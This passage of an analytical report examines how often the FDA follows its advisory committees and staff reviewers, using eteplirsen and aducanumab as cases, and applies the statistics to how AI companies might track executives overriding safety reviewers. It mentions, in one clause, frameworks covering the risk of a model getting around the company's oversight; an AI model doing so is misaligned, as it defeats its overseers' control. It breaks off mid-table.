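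Even with the same data and follow-up, the one-year finding that the FDA leaned towards strictness also depends on whether researchers count disagreements or compare their rates. Most disagreements were FDA decisions against a yes vote, but committees voted yes more than twice as often as they voted no. The FDA went against 15% of yes votes and 12% of no votes, which shows no clear lean and is much like Public Citizen's result.

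The FDA may be better described as reluctant to act than as strict, because it is slow to add warnings as well as to approve drugs. Zhang and colleagues also found that, when the FDA and its committees disagreed, the FDA tended to be less willing to make safety changes. In the three safety disagreements that Daval and colleagues found, the FDA likewise declined to take the step the committee wanted.

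For new uses of existing drugs, longer follow-up made little difference. The FDA's agreement with positive votes rose from 86% at one year to 92% by November 2022, and its agreement with negative votes stayed at 86%. There were only 57 votes on new uses, though, so a few different decisions could have changed this result.

One good reason for a short follow-up, as Public Citizen's researchers pointed out, is that a company can produce little new data in 12 months, so a decision within that time probably rests on roughly the evidence the committee saw. If the FDA approves a drug five years after a negative vote, it may be relying on a trial conducted after the committee met. Daval and colleagues therefore warn that not every disagreement in their count means the FDA overruled its advisers. The FDA usually did not reconvene the committee before approving a drug that had received a negative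 vote, so nobody knows how the members would have voted on the new evidence.

But the evidence can change even in a year. One committee voted to defer a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until more trial results were available, and the FDA approved that use within a year, after the results arrived. A simple count of votes and approvals would treat this as a disagreement, even though the FDA followed the committee's advice to wait.

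With a short follow-up, some late approvals are also counted as refusals. The FDA took more than a year to approve at least 15 of the new drugs that received a positive vote. 3D Communications scored the FDA's first decision after the meeting, which avoids an arbitrary cutoff date but has the same problem. A first rejection counts as a disagreement even if the FDA approves the product later, and the FDA might reject an application over something the committee never voted on, such as a problem at the factory.

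Another weakness of the later check is that it followed some votes for far longer than others. By November 2022, a vote from January 2010 had almost 13 years of follow-up, while one from December 2021 had less than a year. The FDA had more time to go against the older negative votes, so it is harder to tell from this count whether its treatment of negative votes changed.

Researchers who count how often AI companies follow their safety reviewers' advice would also have to choose a follow-up period. Suppose reviewers advise in March against releasing a model, and the company releases it in September with a new filter. A researcher who checks in June will record that the company followed the advice, while one who checks in December will record an override. The outcome scale would describe the case better, as a delay with added safeguards. A published agreement rate should at least come with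 its follow-up period and separate figures for approvals and objections.

### How many meetings the FDA holds

All of these rates cover only the cases that the FDA chose to take to a committee, and those have become much rarer. McKinsey, the consulting firm, counted 543 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2010, or about 54 a year. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Votes on new drugs fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. Meetings without any vote on a regulatory action fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021, so a larger share of the remaining meetings included such a vote.

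Most new drugs now reach the market without a committee meeting. Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last decade* that the share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee before approval fell from 59% early in the 2010s to 6% in 2021. Public Citizen put the share at 52% in 1999 and 24% from 2000 to mid-2006, and McKinsey, which used a somewhat different definition, found a rise to 41% in the second half of the 2000s. The FDA's use of its committees has therefore recovered from a decline before, but that decline was smaller than the recent one.

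Daval and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the decline. The FDA may have become more selective, or it may rely more on its own staff and on industry experts. Meetings also take a lot of preparation. The pandemic could explain some of the fall in 2020 and 2021, but the FDA did meet by video. If the agency now sends its committees mainly the hardest cases, or mainly the ones where it wants public support, recent agreement rates may not be comparable with older ones.

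The available counts after 2021 use different definitions, so they cannot simply extend the earlier series, but both show a sharp fall in meetings in 2025. Jefferies counted an average of 12 meetings a year from 2021 to 2024 and seven in 2025. Its definition must be narrower than that of Daval and colleagues, because it found only five meetings in 2020, when they found 18. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025), in Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills News*, covers all of the FDA's committees and gives 38 meetings in 2024 but only 11 by 6 November 2025, with two more scheduled.

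Jefferies treated George Tidmarsh's remarks that September as a decision to phase out panels on individual drugs. It is less clear whether this became settled policy, since BioSpace reported that he later appeared to soften the remarks, and he resigned in November. Even so, BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* describes a gap in meetings on drug applications that began after July 2025. The FDA's vaccine advisers still met twice during the gap to choose strains for coming seasons.

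The gap ended in spring 2026, when a committee considered two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had cut back sharply on the meetings, resigned in May. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, publicly favoured holding more, and BioSpace reported in July that several were scheduled. The FDA had in effect reversed its policy of the previous autumn, at least for some products.

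Two of the July meetings concerned a cell therapy from Capricor and a melanoma drug from Replimune. The FDA had already rejected both products, Replimune's twice, so its position before the committee met was on the public record, which is unusual and could help researchers. But a later approval could have causes other than the vote, since the FDA had new leaders and Capricor had new trial results. The committee that considered both products had only four standing members shortly before the meetings, so the votes probably depended heavily on whom the FDA appointed as temporary members.

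The FDA has also been taking advice from "expert panels," which none of these studies would count. The panels are not advisory committees and fall outside the law governing those committees, according to FDA officials cited in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. When the FDA asked manufacturers to remove prominent warnings from menopause hormone treatments, Makary, the head of the agency, said the change was "based on" one of these panels, as RAPS reported. A tally of committee votes would miss that decision. Daval and Kesselheim have also questioned whether switching from committees to panels is lawful.

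The revival of the committees may not last. Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December 2026, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that Sara Brenner would take over as acting commissioner. She will be the third person to lead the agency in 2026, and the previous two disagreed widely about how often it should seek outside advice.

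## What predicts disagreement, and what carries over to AI labs

The FDA is most likely to go against an advisory committee when the members are divided. In one large study, the agency also often failed to act when a committee wanted new restrictions on a product already on sale. Either pattern might hold at AI companies, but FDA advisers are outsiders who advise a regulator in public, while a lab's reviewers are employees who privately advise the seller. Cases in which FDA leaders overruled their own staff are probably a better guide to AI labs.

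### Divided votes and safety actions

The main evidence comes from *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, in which Zhang and colleagues studied 376 advisory committee votes. They used logistic regression to estimate how each of several factors changed the odds of disagreement between the committee's vote and the FDA's final action, holding the other factors fixed.

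One predictor was consensus. The FDA was more likely to follow a vote when a larger share of members voted with the majority. BioWorld (2019) reported a p-value below 0.001, which means a link this strong would be very unlikely to appear by chance alone.

This pattern could arise even if united committees have no more influence than divided ones, because hard cases produce both split votes and disagreements between officials and committees. Suppose 95% of qualified experts would approve a drug. A committee would almost certainly vote for it, and an official who thought like a typical expert would disagree with the committee about 5% of the time. If only 55% of experts would approve the drug, the vote could go either way, and the official would disagree with the committee nearly half the time, even without knowing how it voted. Officials may also feel freer to go against a narrow majority,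 but the regression cannot separate the two explanations.

The FDA also sometimes has information the committee did not. In July 2019 it approved selinexor, a blood-cancer drug, although a committee had voted 8–5 to wait for results from a later trial. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reported that the agency had seen confidential early data from that trial.

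The other predictor was the kind of decision. The counts that Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, took from the study work out as follows:

| What the committee voted on | Votes | FDA disagreed | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new product | 271 | 56 | 21% |
| A new use of an existing product | 78 | 14 | 18% |
| A safety action | 27 | 13 | 48% |

A safety action could be a new warning, a programme to manage a drug's risks, or a withdrawal from the market. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the FDA was less restrictive than its advisers, in that it had not taken the recommended step within a year.

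This second result is shakier. With only 27 votes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 68%. Joseph Ross, a co-author of the study, told MedCity News that lack of consensus was the only predictor, although the published abstract also lists safety actions. Daval and colleagues, who followed drug votes for longer, found that the FDA went against only three of 26 safety recommendations. The two studies cover different votes, and Zhang's includes medical devices, but the gap suggests that the FDA may be slow, rather than unwilling, to restrict products on the market.

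Zhang and her co-authors explain the agency's general caution in a similar way. A committee has to vote on the day of its meeting, while the FDA can ask the company for more studies and postpone its decision. Of the 48 new products that the FDA turned down after a favourable vote, 29 later won approval. Zhang also suggested to BioWorld that the agency avoids new actions of any kind to protect its credibility.

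Members' conflicts of interest, statements by public speakers, and coverage in three major newspapers in the six months before the meeting did not predict overrides, although people often blame these factors. Unmet medical need, judged by whether the product had legal status as a rare-disease treatment or a place in a special FDA programme, did not predict overrides either.

These results do not rule out that speakers influence the FDA. According to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings* (2025), testimony at recent meetings overwhelmingly favoured approval. If speakers support nearly every drug, their support can do little to predict which votes the FDA will reject, even if officials listen to them. The study also reduced each meeting to a single vote, which, as Zhang told Brennan, hides any hesitation members expressed.

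### What predicts a member's vote

A conflict of interest could change how an adviser votes without making an override more likely. Suppose a member's consulting work for a drug's manufacturer changes their vote, turning a 6–7 vote against approval into a 7–6 vote in favor, and the FDA then approves the drug. The case counts as agreement, even though the conflict changed the advice and perhaps the decision. The absence of a link between conflicts and overrides is therefore weak evidence about whether conflicts affect advice.

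The largest study of individual votes, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), did find a link between financial ties and voting. It covered 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. That would raise a 50% chance of a favourable vote to about 60%. For members who served on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

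Some smaller studies have found no clear link between members' ties to the company and their votes. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings*, examined 476 votes from 1998 to 2018. Only 33 came from members with ties to the company, and the estimated odds ratio was 1.18, with a plausible range of 0.56 to 2.39. That range includes the larger study's estimate of 1.49, so the two results are compatible. Conflicts also became rarer on this committee, falling from about a third of votes before 2006 to a tenth or less afterwards. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and described the evidence on members' votes as mixed.

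Most of this research looks at direct payments and may miss other ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found that 38% of voting meetings between 2013 and 2022 included a patient or consumer representative active in an advocacy group with drug-company funding. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. They did not test whether these ties changed any votes.

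A similar question is whether the FDA chooses temporary members who already share its view. Chaudhry and colleagues worked out how each meeting would have gone if only the temporary members or only the permanent members had voted. The FDA's decision matched the temporary members' majority in 88% of meetings and the permanent members' majority in 81%. At the 18 meetings where it matched only one group, it matched the temporary members 12 times. Chance could easily produce a 12–6 split, so this is weak evidence that the FDA selects for agreement.

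When the temporary members differed from the FDA, they usually wanted fewer restrictions. In nine of their 11 mismatches, they favoured keeping or putting a drug on the market without new warnings, compared with 10 of 17 for the permanent members. Specialists in a disease may be keener on new treatments for it, or the FDA may pick keener specialists, but it isn't possible to tell which from the voting record.

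### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Their muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. They lose physical abilities in childhood and adolescence and die in their teens, twenties or thirties. In 2016 the United States had no approved treatment. The company Sarepta had developed eteplirsen, a drug meant to help about 13% of patients produce a shortened form of the protein.

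The main trial had 12 patients, and its exciting early results proved unreliable. Sarepta was seeking accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a laboratory measure, here the amount of dystrophin in muscle. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit to patients, and the company must run further trials to confirm that benefit.

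The FDA's acting chief scientist later reconstructed the decision from internal records and interviews in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). According to that report, Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, acknowledged leaning towards approval as early as 2014, the year before Sarepta applied. Her staff recalled that she often told them they were being unreasonable and encouraged them to find a way to approve the drug. She also had them join her at meetings with patient groups, which one reviewer described as intense and intimidating.

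Woodcock then played an unusually large part in the advisory committee's April 2016 meeting. She asked for a longer public session than normal and tried unsuccessfully to change the order of the questions. At the meeting she reminded members that rejecting a drug that works is also a serious mistake. The committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and two patient representatives.

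The agency's own reviewers were less divided. Ellis Unger, who headed the office reviewing the drug, wrote that the neurology, statistics and clinical pharmacology reviewers all thought Sarepta had not shown that the drug worked at the dose it had studied. RAPS reported that he said his own office and the Office of New Drugs above it agreed.

According to Unger, Woodcock had not yet seen drafts of the staff's final reviews when she told them in early May that she intended to approve the drug. She later explained that she already knew their views from briefings. Senior reviewers urged her to wait for results from a second trial, and in June the FDA asked Sarepta for them. The results showed that dystrophin had risen by only about 0.3% of the normal level. Woodcock found this disappointing but decided in July to approve the drug. She signed her decision two days before Unger finished his own.

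Woodcock argued that the FDA should accept more uncertainty when a disease is rare and fatal, and that she had more experience with such cases than the review team. But she also told Borio's board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized". She thought that without an approval, the company would run out of money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs.

Unger appealed. The board found that he had been able to make his case and that the drug centre had considered the relevant evidence, so it did not recommend sending the decision back. But it urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to arrange a proper review of the science, because no formal process had yet provided one. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*.

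The reviewers were overruled, but they probably still had some influence. Woodcock had a draft decision ready in May, and waiting for the second trial delayed it by several weeks. On the outcome scale, that would count as "delayed", although a simple tally would show only an override.

By July, some of the staff had stopped objecting. One reviewer told the board that he or she knew the scientific literature well enough to answer the new arguments in Woodcock's draft, but saw no point because Woodcock had already decided. Unger emailed that his colleagues had "no additional comments". Anyone who found only that email might conclude that the reviewers now agreed with Woodcock.

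### Aducanumab

A better-known case is the FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab (brand name Aduhelm) for Alzheimer's disease. The drug's manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an independent analysis suggested they would fail. The company and FDA staff then began re-examining the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report on an investigation by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the two sides over 12 months, many of which the FDA had not properly recorded.

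An FDA statistician concluded in September 2019 that the evidence that Biogen's drug worked was not good enough. After the statisticians raised concerns, their colleagues stopped inviting them to the working group. FDA staff and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing paper for the advisory committee, although the two normally submit separate ones. The statisticians saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA's own internal review later found that the paper leaned towards approval and that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's reviewers disagreed so strongly. The review did not object to how closely the FDA and Biogen had worked together before Biogen applied for approval.

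Despite the favourable briefing, none of the committee's 11 members recommended approval in November 2020. In April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback on standard approval. The FDA then switched to accelerated approval, which it granted in June on the grounds that the drug reduced a type of plaque in the brain. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that route, and three committee members resigned in protest.

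Aducanumab appears in tallies as an approval after a negative vote, but the committee and the FDA had answered different questions. The objections seem to have mattered, since FDA leaders told the investigators that they changed their approach only after the council's feedback. The drug still reached the market, but Biogen now had to complete another trial by August 2029 to confirm that it helped patients.

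The restrictions that followed came from elsewhere. The FDA approved the drug for Alzheimer's disease in general, then narrowed the approval to the early stages about a month later, after widespread criticism. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover it only in approved studies. Biogen had projected peak sales of up to $18 billion a year, but it earned $3 million from the drug in 2021. The FDA told ABC News that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and had begun making changes in line with the investigators' recommendations.

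### Why eteplirsen is the closer parallel

At an AI company, the people who review a model work for the person who decides on its release. Their position is like Unger's in the eteplirsen case, while the advisory committee has no real equivalent. Unger and his colleagues reported to Woodcock, knew her opinion before they had finished their work, and had to decide how long to keep arguing. Like a chief executive, Woodcock considered a company's finances as well as the evidence. But her pay did not depend on Sarepta's survival, while a chief executive usually has a large personal stake in the company's success.

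The aducanumab case is a useful warning about how staff can be left out of a review, particularly for AI companies, where reviewers and developers may work together every day. But the best-documented override in that case was of an outside committee that had voted publicly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no such vote.

A similar case followed eteplirsen, involving another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, a gene therapy. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, approved it for four- and five-year-olds. Citeline's *Sarepta’s Elevidys* reported that the clinical, statistical and pharmacology teams had all recommended against it. Unlike most company staff, FDA reviewers have a formal way to dispute such decisions. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* says each FDA centre decides whether to adopt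 the recommended practices for handling disputes.

Milder disagreements among FDA staff are common. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) covers 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. For 42 of them (24%), at least one reviewer disagreed about matters such as whether to approve the drug, its safety or which patients should receive it. These drugs were more likely than the others to carry the FDA's strongest warning from the start (48% against 31%) and less likely to need a new safety measure later (38% against 62%).

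Internal objections may have led the FDA to add protections before approval. Alternatively, drugs with obvious dangers may have attracted both objections and strong warnings. The study also covers only drugs that won approval. Still, it suggests looking for changes in safeguards at AI companies, where a reviewer's objection may lead to a stricter filter on a model without delaying its release.

### Hypotheses about AI companies

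If the FDA's pattern carries over, executives will override divided reviewers more often than united ones. Testing this would require a record of each reviewer's position, since the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can turn a split into a single recommendation. The pattern could also reverse, because an employee who openly opposes a launch may be risking a career, unlike an FDA adviser who votes no, and an executive might reasonably take the objection as a sign of serious trouble. Even at the FDA, Woodcock overruled the eteplirsen reviewers when they were nearly united.

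Companies will probably also resist recommendations to restrict models that are already on sale. Customers will have built products on the model, the company will be earning money from it, and a restriction may look like an admission of error. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten a filter much faster than the FDA can change a drug's label, so executives may readily accept small restrictions and resist only withdrawals or broad limits on access. If the company has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so reviewers have little left to recommend.

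The direction of overrides will probably differ at AI companies too. The FDA's habit of postponing new actions keeps unapproved drugs off the market. An AI company preparing a launch has a date, a marketing plan and competitors, so it has more to lose by postponing. Its executives are likely to release models against advice more often than they hold back models the reviewers have cleared. However, a chief executive who fears a lawsuit or a public disaster could be more cautious than the reviewers, and one short of computing power may delay a model the reviewers consider safe.

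Conflicts of interest are harder to study inside a lab because every reviewer draws a salary from the company and may own shares in it, which leaves no unconflicted group for comparison. The closest match in the FDA research is members with ties to only one company, the group that showed a bias. This suggests that employees will judge a model more favourably than outside assessors who work with several AI companies. A researcher could test this by giving both groups the same evidence and asking each for its recommendation before it saw the other's. The result might go the other way, since people who choose to work on AI safety may worry more than most about the risks, and outside assessors may want to be invited back.

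Aducanumab also suggests the hypothesis that an objection may change the route to release rather than stop it. If reviewers oppose a general launch, executives might offer the model as a limited preview or argue that a different rule applies. This could be a sensible compromise or a way around the review, depending on whether the new route reduces the danger the reviewers identified.

Even if all these patterns held, an AI company's agreement rate would not be comparable to the FDA's. The FDA now sends few drugs to a committee, and probably picks difficult ones, while a lab's reviewers also see routine releases that nobody would oppose. A lab could therefore have a higher agreement rate than the FDA even if its executives were less willing to listen. A fairer comparison would use only releases that reviewers had serious doubts about, or compare the lab's record with that of FDA staff, who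 review every drug application.

The FDA also applies standards set by law, and after it approves a drug, insurers can still refuse to pay for it and hospitals can refuse to use it, as they did with aducanumab. AI companies write most of their own release standards and can sell directly to the public. An override at a lab may have larger consequences than one at the FDA because fewer people can keep the product from reaching users.

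The main practical limit is the small number of cases. Zhang and colleagues analysed 83 disagreements collected over eight years, and only 13 of them concerned safety actions. A single AI company that published every recommendation might need many years to produce as many disagreements, and by then its models, reviewers and rules would have changed.

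## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

If an AI company published every recommendation its safety reviewers made and what its executives then did, anyone could calculate how often the two agreed. A high agreement rate wouldn't prove that the executives listen to the reviewers. The rate could also be high because the company releases nearly every model anyway, because awkward cases never reach the reviewers, or because developers have already fixed the problems that would have drawn an objection.

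### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who each say yes most of the time will often agree, even if neither influences the other. In the later of the two counts by Daval and colleagues, committees had supported 147 of 207 new drugs, and the FDA had approved 162 of the 207. An agency that approved every drug without looking at the votes would have matched all 147 favourable votes, for an agreement rate of 71%. The FDA's actual rate of 88% is clearly higher than 71%, which is a fairer baseline than zero.

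Kappa is the most common statistic for making this kind of correction. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sides would agree if their decisions were unrelated but each kept its usual share of yeses. The committees voted yes 71.0% of the time and the FDA approved 78.3% of the drugs, so by chance both would favour the same drug in 55.6% of cases (0.710 × 0.783) and both would oppose it in 6.3% (0.290 × 0.217). Chance agreement is therefore about 62%. Observed agreement was 87.9%, so kappa is (0.879 − 0.619) ÷ (1 − 0.619), or about 0.68.

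Researchers usually read a kappa above 0.6 as high agreement and one below 0.4 as poor, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017). By that standard the FDA and its committees agree well, and much more than their general tendency to favour approval would explain. The imaginary agency that approves everything has a kappa of exactly 0, because its 71% agreement is all due to chance. Kappa can therefore reveal this kind of rubber-stamping, which a raw agreement rate partly hides.

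Kappa can still stay nearly the same when agreement on one kind of vote changes. It was 0.69 one year after the votes and almost the same in the later count, although the FDA's agreement with negative votes fell from 88% to 67% in between. Kappa also depends on which votes are counted. Including the eight replaced votes that Daval and colleagues left out of the later count lowers kappa to 0.63.

A negative vote may mean "not yet" rather than "no". According to RAPS, Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, suggested that the FDA's real question to its committees seems to be "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" If so, for some of the 20 drugs that the FDA approved after a negative vote, the committee meant "not yet" and the agency waited. Counting all 20 as agreement would raise the agreement rate from 88% to 98%. That is surely too high, since the FDA approved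 some of these drugs before it had the results the committee wanted to see, but the true figure could be anywhere in between.

The bigger problem is how kappa defines chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes a common criticism, that kappa treats people as if they were guessing. Two experts may both say yes to most cases because most cases deserve a yes, but kappa discounts that agreement as chance.

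Kappa does not remove enough agreement to isolate influence. It removes agreement due to each side's general tendency to approve or reject, but keeps agreement that comes from both sides reading the same clinical trial. If FDA officials wrote down each decision before the committee met and never looked at the vote, kappa could still be 0.68, even though the committees had no influence.

### When the company releases nearly everything

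Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, which is probably normal at an AI company. Zec and her co-authors had three people classify 57 clinical trials, partly by whether each trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. The three agreed on this 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04. Nearly all the trials had used individuals, so the formula counted almost all of the agreement as chance.

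The same thing could happen with 20 AI models. Suppose the reviewers object to one model, and the executives release it but hold back a different one. The two sides agree on 18 of the 20 models, or 90%, but kappa is slightly below zero. If the executives instead hold back only the model the reviewers objected to, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. Changing the executives' decisions on two models moves kappa from the bottom of its usual scale to the top.

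If the reviewers endorse every model and the company releases every model, kappa is undefined, because observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Since the reviewers never objected to a release, there is no way to tell whether the executives follow their recommendations or would have released every model regardless.

Zec and her co-authors recommend a different statistic, AC1, when one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Its estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 50%, so AC1 does not fall sharply just because almost every answer is yes. AC1 is 0.81 for the FDA's new-drug votes and 1, the maximum, for a company with 20 endorsements and 20 releases.

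AC1 makes sense for checking whether two people classify things the same way, but it is arguably worse than kappa for studying influence. The agency that approves every drug without reading the votes scores 0.61 on AC1, which would count as high agreement by the usual standard for kappa. The company with 20 endorsements also scores 1 whether or not its reviewers have any influence.

Separate rates for clearances and objections, like the FDA's 97% and 67%, avoid this problem. The agency that approves everything would follow 100% of favourable votes and none of the unfavourable ones. An outsider learns more from the objection rate, because a company that wants to sell a model will readily accept advice to release it.

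### What zero objections can show

A company with no objections on record has no second rate to report, but a run of clearances can easily be used to calculate an upper limit on how often its reviewers block models.

If reviewers block each model with probability *p*, independently of their other reviews, the probability that they block none of *n* models is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest blocking rate reasonably consistent with a record of no blocks is the one that makes this probability 5%, so the upper 95% bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

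| Reviews with no model blocked | Upper 95% bound on the blocking rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Medical researchers do the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the bound at about 3/*n*. It is meant for samples of more than 30, and its bound of 30% for 10 reviews is a little too high. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that the full formula also allows a stricter standard. At 99% confidence, the bound for 20 reviews rises from 14% to 21%.

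Ten clean reviews could come from reviewers who would block one model in four or from reviewers who would never block anything. A company that releases a few major models a year would need more than a decade to show that its blocking rate is below 5%. Ten clearances in a row do suggest that a lab's reviewers object less often than FDA committees, which opposed 29% of new drugs in the later count. At that rate, a run of ten would happen only about 3% of the time. But the difference may just be because the FDA sends its committees harder cases.

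The bound also assumes the reviews are independent. Ten reviews of small updates to the same model, done by the same people using the same tests, are closer to one independent review than to ten, because reviewers who missed a danger the first time will probably miss it the other nine times.

A worse problem is that the list of models can leave out the ones that reviewers blocked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. An outsider who looks through an AI company's system cards will find no blocked models, because a company normally publishes a system card with a model it releases. If the reviewers had stopped five other models, the list would look the same. The calculation works only with a complete list of the models that went to review, including those that were never released.

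Even with a complete list, the bound applies only to blocking. Reviewers who never block a model may still have added safeguards to half the models they reviewed.

### Which drugs reach a committee

An agreement rate leaves out every decision on which nobody asked for advice. Of the 482 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021, only 114 went to an advisory committee first, according to research that Craven reported. By 2021, the share had fallen to 6%. The committees supported 104 of the 114 drugs and opposed 10. So although the FDA nearly always followed a favourable vote, only 22% of its approvals in those years had one.

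US law encourages the FDA to consult outside advisers but does not require it. Public Citizen points out that for a drug with an active ingredient new to the market, the agency must either refer the application to an advisory committee or explain in writing why it did not. An FDA spokesperson quoted in *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* (2023) said the decision was usually up to the review division, meaning the staff who evaluate the drug.

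Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, said in the same article that committees get the "tougher calls" and drugs that are the first of their kind. KFF Health News likewise reported that the FDA calls on committees mainly for important new types of medicine and especially tricky decisions, and often to help settle disagreements among its own staff. If the FDA chooses drugs for committee review only for these reasons, the agreement rate understates how often the FDA and its committees would agree across all drugs, because the rate leaves out the easy decisions.

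Selection could also raise the agreement rate. Suppose the committee and the agency would disagree about nine of 30 difficult drugs. If the agency holds a meeting on all 30, the two will agree 70% of the time. If officials can guess five of the nine unwelcome votes in advance and skip those meetings, agreement rises to 21 out of 25, or 84%, even though the officials are no more willing to take advice and have asked for it on five fewer drugs.

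Nobody knows how much of this happens. Forrest and colleagues raise the possibility that the FDA calls committees selectively to manage its reputation, and warn that, to the extent it does, the agreement in the published studies "may be partly artifactual". Daval and colleagues found that the agreement rate stayed fairly steady from year to year, even though the number of meetings fell sharply. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect the rate to have changed if the FDA had started picking friendlier or harder cases as meetings declined. But the yearly numbers are small, and the two kinds of selection could cancel out.

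Whether the FDA refers a product to an advisory committee can depend on who is in charge. The agency planned a committee meeting on Capricor's Duchenne treatment for July 2025, but an official, Vinay Prasad, cancelled it, and the agency rejected the product. The FDA's new leaders later scheduled another meeting, which took place a year after the original date. Capricor's chief executive told BioSpace that she was surprised by the decision to hold one and wondered whether it was simply a response to the acting commissioner's wishes. A tally of committee votes would omit the 2025 rejection because the planned meeting never took place.

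The 482-drug study recommends that the FDA publish its criteria for referring a drug to an advisory committee. People could then check each decision to skip a committee against criteria set in advance. An AI company could publish similar criteria for its models.

### AI releases that can skip a full review

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release to outsiders, but three other kinds of deployment can happen without a full review.

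Minor versions are the most common. The framework covers an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one), if its abilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount. If OpenAI has found that the original model does not cross the High threshold, models derived from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a big increase in ability. This is a little circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it is unexpectedly capable. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework partly addresses this with "light touch evaluations" when the company releases an updated model, but OpenAI says only that it may run them.

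Counts of reviewed releases can also miss models used inside the company. The Preparedness Framework includes only some of the agents that staff use, and the newer framework covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A model that helps OpenAI's researchers for months may therefore never enter the count, or may enter it only when the company decides to sell the model.

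The least obvious gap arises when an existing model gets new tools. Connecting a model to a web browser, a company's email or laboratory equipment can make it more dangerous without changing the model itself. Under OpenAI's thresholds, for example, one way a model can reach the Critical level in biology is by completing the whole process of making a biological threat once someone connects it to the right equipment. The Preparedness Framework covers significant new features if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply because of them. The newer framework likewise lists riskier integrations as a possible reason to update a model's report. In both cases, someone at OpenAI has to judge that the change is big enough.

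OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception could matter more as companies release models faster.

These exemptions are defensible. Lurie argued that calling a committee for every new opioid would have wasted time, because some were only minor variants of the one before. Most small model updates are probably minor variants too. OpenAI's procedure is also better than the FDA's in one respect. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases about what the framework covers, so once it hears about a case, it can decide to review it, which an FDA committee cannot do.

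An agreement rate is easy to misread when some releases are exempt from review. Suppose a company reviews five major models in a year, and the executives overrule the reviewers on one of them. Its agreement rate is 80%. If it also sends the reviewers 45 minor updates, and they clear every one, the rate rises to 98%. The company might submit those updates because it is unusually careful, or because it wants to raise the rate. If a minor update skipped review and turned out to be dangerous, the rate would not change. To interpret the rate, an outsider would need a list of all the company's releases and internal deployments, showing whether each had a full review, a lighter one or none.

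### Problems fixed before the review

Even a complete list would leave out changes that companies make because they expect a reviewer to object. Suppose three companies each develop 20 models, six of which start out with a problem that a competent reviewer would object to.

| What happens at the company | Models the reviewers clear | Models released | Agreement rate | Kappa | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
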